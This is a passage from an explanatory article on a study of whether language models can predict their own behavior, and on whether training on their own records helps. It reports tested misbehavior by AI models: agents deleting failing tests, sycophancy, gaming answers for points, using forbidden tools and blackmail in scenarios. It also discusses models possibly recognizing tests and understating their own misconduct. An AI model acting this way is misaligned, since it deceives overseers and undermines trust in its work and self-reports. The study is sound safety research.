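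As in Contreras's study, random error in the measured behavior limits the correlation that even a perfect predictor could reach. Suppose a model would abandon 30 percent of its correct answers in a subject over the long run. Measured on 20 questions, the rate will typically come out about 10 percentage points too high or too low. If the true rates also vary between subjects by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the correlation between true and measured rates is

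10 / √(10² + 10²) = .71.

Blandfort and Pawar call this limit the noise ceiling. They estimated it for each model and test by simulating repeated measurements. They excluded combinations of model and test where the ceiling was below .71 or the model behaved identically in every situation, which left 93 of 108. Predictions from the exact items typically reached only 27 percent of the ceiling, so noise explains little of their weakness.

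The researchers also needed to compare the model's self-predictions with an outside view, a forecast made without consulting the model. To predict where Llama will give in, for example, a researcher can average the rates at which other models gave in on each subject. These averages correlated .53 with the target model's behavior, more than twice the correlation for the model's own predictions.

That isn't a fair contest, because the outside view uses measurements of other models on the same test. Its main purpose is to estimate how much of a model's behavior is peculiar to it. If r is the correlation with other models' behavior and c is the noise ceiling, the peculiar share of the reliable variance is

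1 − (r/c)².

With r = .80 and c = .90, for example, other models account for 79 percent of the variance that can be measured reliably. A model's self-knowledge could explain at most the remaining 21 percent, and perhaps less, since some of that may be something a model could not report.

The share was about 4 percent for exam knowledge, because models mostly do poorly on the same subjects. A failure to show self-knowledge there means little. The share was 76 percent for the different treatment of applicants, so self-knowledge should be much easier to detect on that test. There, models' predictions about themselves from the exact items correlated .26 with their behavior, as did their predictions about AI agents in general.

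### Whose behavior the answers describe

On average, models' answers about AI agents in general predicted behavior as well as their answers about themselves (.28 and .24), and the small difference could easily be chance. Seeing the items therefore helped models predict how an AI assistant would behave, but there was no sign that they were drawing on knowledge of themselves.

Other models' answers about themselves did better still, at .35, but this figure had the advantage of averaging several models' predictions, which removes some of the errors each model makes alone, much as averaging does for people's acts. In a fairer comparison, which took one model's answers at a time, the answers correlated .27 with that model's own behavior and .25 with the behavior of the others. If models were describing themselves, their answers should have correlated much more strongly with their own behavior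 than with that of other models.

Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether the difference between an agent's prediction about itself and its prediction about AI agents in general reflects self-knowledge. Suppose a coding agent says it would delete failing tests in 20 percent of database jobs, and that AI agents in general would do so in 10 percent. If the extra 10 points reflect self-knowledge, the agent should also delete tests more often in those jobs than other agents do. Across situations, the predicted difference should correlate with the actual difference between the agent's rate and the average of the others. On the data used to develop the study, these correlations ranged from −.03 to .05 in four versions of the question, and none was clearly different from zero.

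A model's own record helped for the same reason the exact items did. When a model saw how it had behaved in other situations, its predictions correlated .19 with its behavior, compared with .04 when it worked from a description. But Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record, predicted the model's behavior better, at .28. Sonnet might just be a better reader, so the researchers had each of the six smaller models read the records of all six. Their predictions correlated .24 with behavior when they read their own records and .25 when they read another model's. So a version of Osberg and Shrauger's advice works on language models, but anyone else with the record can predict a model's behavior equally well.

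One result, however, is weak evidence of self-knowledge. After allowing for other models' behavior, predictions from the exact items still correlated .12 with a model's own behavior, mainly on sycophancy and the treatment of applicants. This correlation could also reflect ordinary skill at reading the items, which the average of a few other models doesn't fully capture.

### Less flattery, but no smaller errors

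Asking "would you" did change how high the models' predictions were. On the six tests where a high rate means misbehavior, models given a description of the test predicted rates for themselves that averaged 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. The difference was 32 points on one test, about picking wrong answers for points, and averaged about 11 on the other five. When models saw the exact items, the average difference across the six tests was 9 points. On exam knowledge, where a high rate is to a model's credit, models given a description rated themselves 7 points higher than AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results.

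*Holier Than Thou?* reports experiments in which people believed more strongly that they were morally better than others when they considered unethical acts than when they considered ethical ones.

But people's predictions about others were also more accurate than their predictions about themselves, and the models' were not. When the models predicted behavior from a description, they missed by an average of 25 points for themselves and 27 for AI agents in general. On the test of picking wrong answers for points, their self-reports were only 2 points too low on average, while their answers about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. Asking about agents in general removed much of the tilt toward good behavior but left errors of about the same size.

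The two questions seem to prompt different kinds of answer. When models were asked what they would do, their answers were often policies, such as "I would not". When they were asked about AI agents in general, their answers were more often estimates of frequency. In one comparison, 72 percent of the individual answers to the first question were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent for the second.

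Blandfort and Pawar tried several ways around this denial. One was a list experiment, a survey technique for embarrassing subjects in which respondents say only how many acts on a list they would do. Comparing answers for lists with and without the sensitive act gives its rate without anyone having to admit to it. Across six models and four tests, these estimates did not correlate with behavior. The researchers also reworded questions in slang and added that models do this all the time, which resembles a cheap talk script. One such prompt worked well for one model on one test (a correlation of .47) but failed on the others. Prompts that pushed models to answer zero less often generally made the correlations worse, so the extra admissions did not match how the models behaved.

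Telling models exactly how the researchers would measure a behavior sometimes made their predictions less accurate. Given a general description, one Gemini model predicted that it would pick wrong answers for points 75 percent of the time. When the question named the behavior plainly, its average prediction fell to zero. A question that describes an act more closely can therefore get a less accurate answer if the description also makes the act sound bad. Models did somewhat better when they chose which of two situations would make them more likely to act, instead of stating a rate. These choices correlated .22 with their behavior.

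A company can ask its coding agent which jobs tend to lead agents in general to delete failing tests. This is a quick way to identify those jobs, but it can't reveal that this agent, unlike others, deletes tests mostly in database jobs. If the company has measured a similar agent, those measurements will probably predict its own agent's behavior better than asking it about agents in general or about itself, but they can't reveal how this agent differs either.

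### Training a model on its own record

Two earlier studies were more encouraging. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers to single prompts. Each model predicted itself better than a different model trained on the same answers did, and Binder's team concluded that a model has some access to itself that outsiders lack. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a habit, such as making risky financial choices or writing insecure code. The trained models could describe the habit even though the examples never described it.

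These findings are more compatible with the 2026 results than they may seem. Betley's models had strong new habits that set them apart from ordinary assistants, so they had something distinctive to report. Blandfort and Pawar's correlations measure whether a model can predict in which situations it will take more risks, and a model that just calls itself a risk-taker hasn't made that prediction. Binder's models predicted one answer at a time.

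Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder's kind of training on four models and confirmed that it works for single answers. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, compared with 43.2 percent for always guessing the most common answer. But the correlation between its self-reports and its behavior across situations barely changed (.18 to .19), and the score for its predictions from exact items rose only from .45 to .50. The other three models also learned to predict single answers without clearly improving at the broader task. Predicting one's next answer therefore seems to be a different skill from knowing how one tends to behave.

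They then trained four models directly on their own rates. The target was each model's tendency to say yes, measured as how much more often it endorsed a behavior when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". All four learned to predict this tendency much better on new kinds of question, but the training also changed the tendency, by an average of 27 percentage points in Llama and 5 in Gemma 4 31B.

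Training a model to predict its own behavior can change that behavior. Suppose a developer trains an agent to report that it deletes tests in 30 percent of jobs, and the training lowers the true rate to 20 percent. The agent's report is now too high. The developer can measure again and train it to say 20 percent, but the rate may change again. The report becomes accurate only when further training no longer changes the behavior.

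The evidence for this is uneven. After training, Qwen 2.5 72B's predictions correlated more strongly with its old behavior (.95) than with its new behavior (.85), as the argument implies. Blandfort and Pawar also say that Llama partly described its old behavior, but their published figures show a closer match with its new behavior (.93) than with its old (.74). The training clearly changes behavior, but sometimes the self-description changes too.

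The gains were also narrow. In all four models, self-reports about the treatment of applicants improved more than the outside view did, which suggests that the models learned something about themselves. There was no consistent improvement on sycophancy or exam knowledge.

### Tests that a model might recognize

Blandfort and Pawar can't rule out that models recognized some of the tests. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test would make its self-predictions look too high, whereas most were too low, so this kind of recognition doesn't explain the flattery. But a model might also misbehave more freely in a story it takes for fiction. Its claim that it would never blackmail a real executive could then be true, even if it blackmails an imaginary one. (Claude Opus 4 did the opposite in Anthropic's study, blackmailing more often when it concluded that the situation was real.)

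Recognizing the test may matter most for the leading models. Both Claude Sonnet 5 entries and both GPT-5.5 entries never misbehaved in the blackmail and other severe scenarios. These models may be safe or may have noticed the test. The researchers had to exclude these results because there was no variation to predict, and this affects the average level error. On the test with forbidden tools, the remaining nine entries understated their misconduct by an average of 42 points. The three excluded entries predicted no misconduct and committed none, and including them would lower the average to about 32.

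The tests where self-knowledge could have helped most were not always good at detecting it. The researchers estimated that 97 percent of the reliable variation in breaking airline policy was specific to each model. But the final data covered only seven situations, and the models saw how each conversation began but not how the customer would keep pressing, which might make prediction hard for a person too.

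A model might know that it is more sycophantic than other models without knowing in which cases, and the main correlations would not detect that knowledge either. The levels of the answers show little sign of it, since a model's self-reports missed its actual behavior by nearly as much as the average of other models' self-reports did. Contreras's comparison across 25 models also gives little evidence of it.

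Newer and larger models may do better. On the four tests suitable for the comparison, the correlations for the leading models' self-reports were only .02 higher than those for the smaller models', but the interval runs from −.12 to .17, and the leading models used little or no reasoning. A larger study could still find an improvement, and it should also ask the models the same questions about AI agents in general to check whether the improvement is related to self-knowledge.
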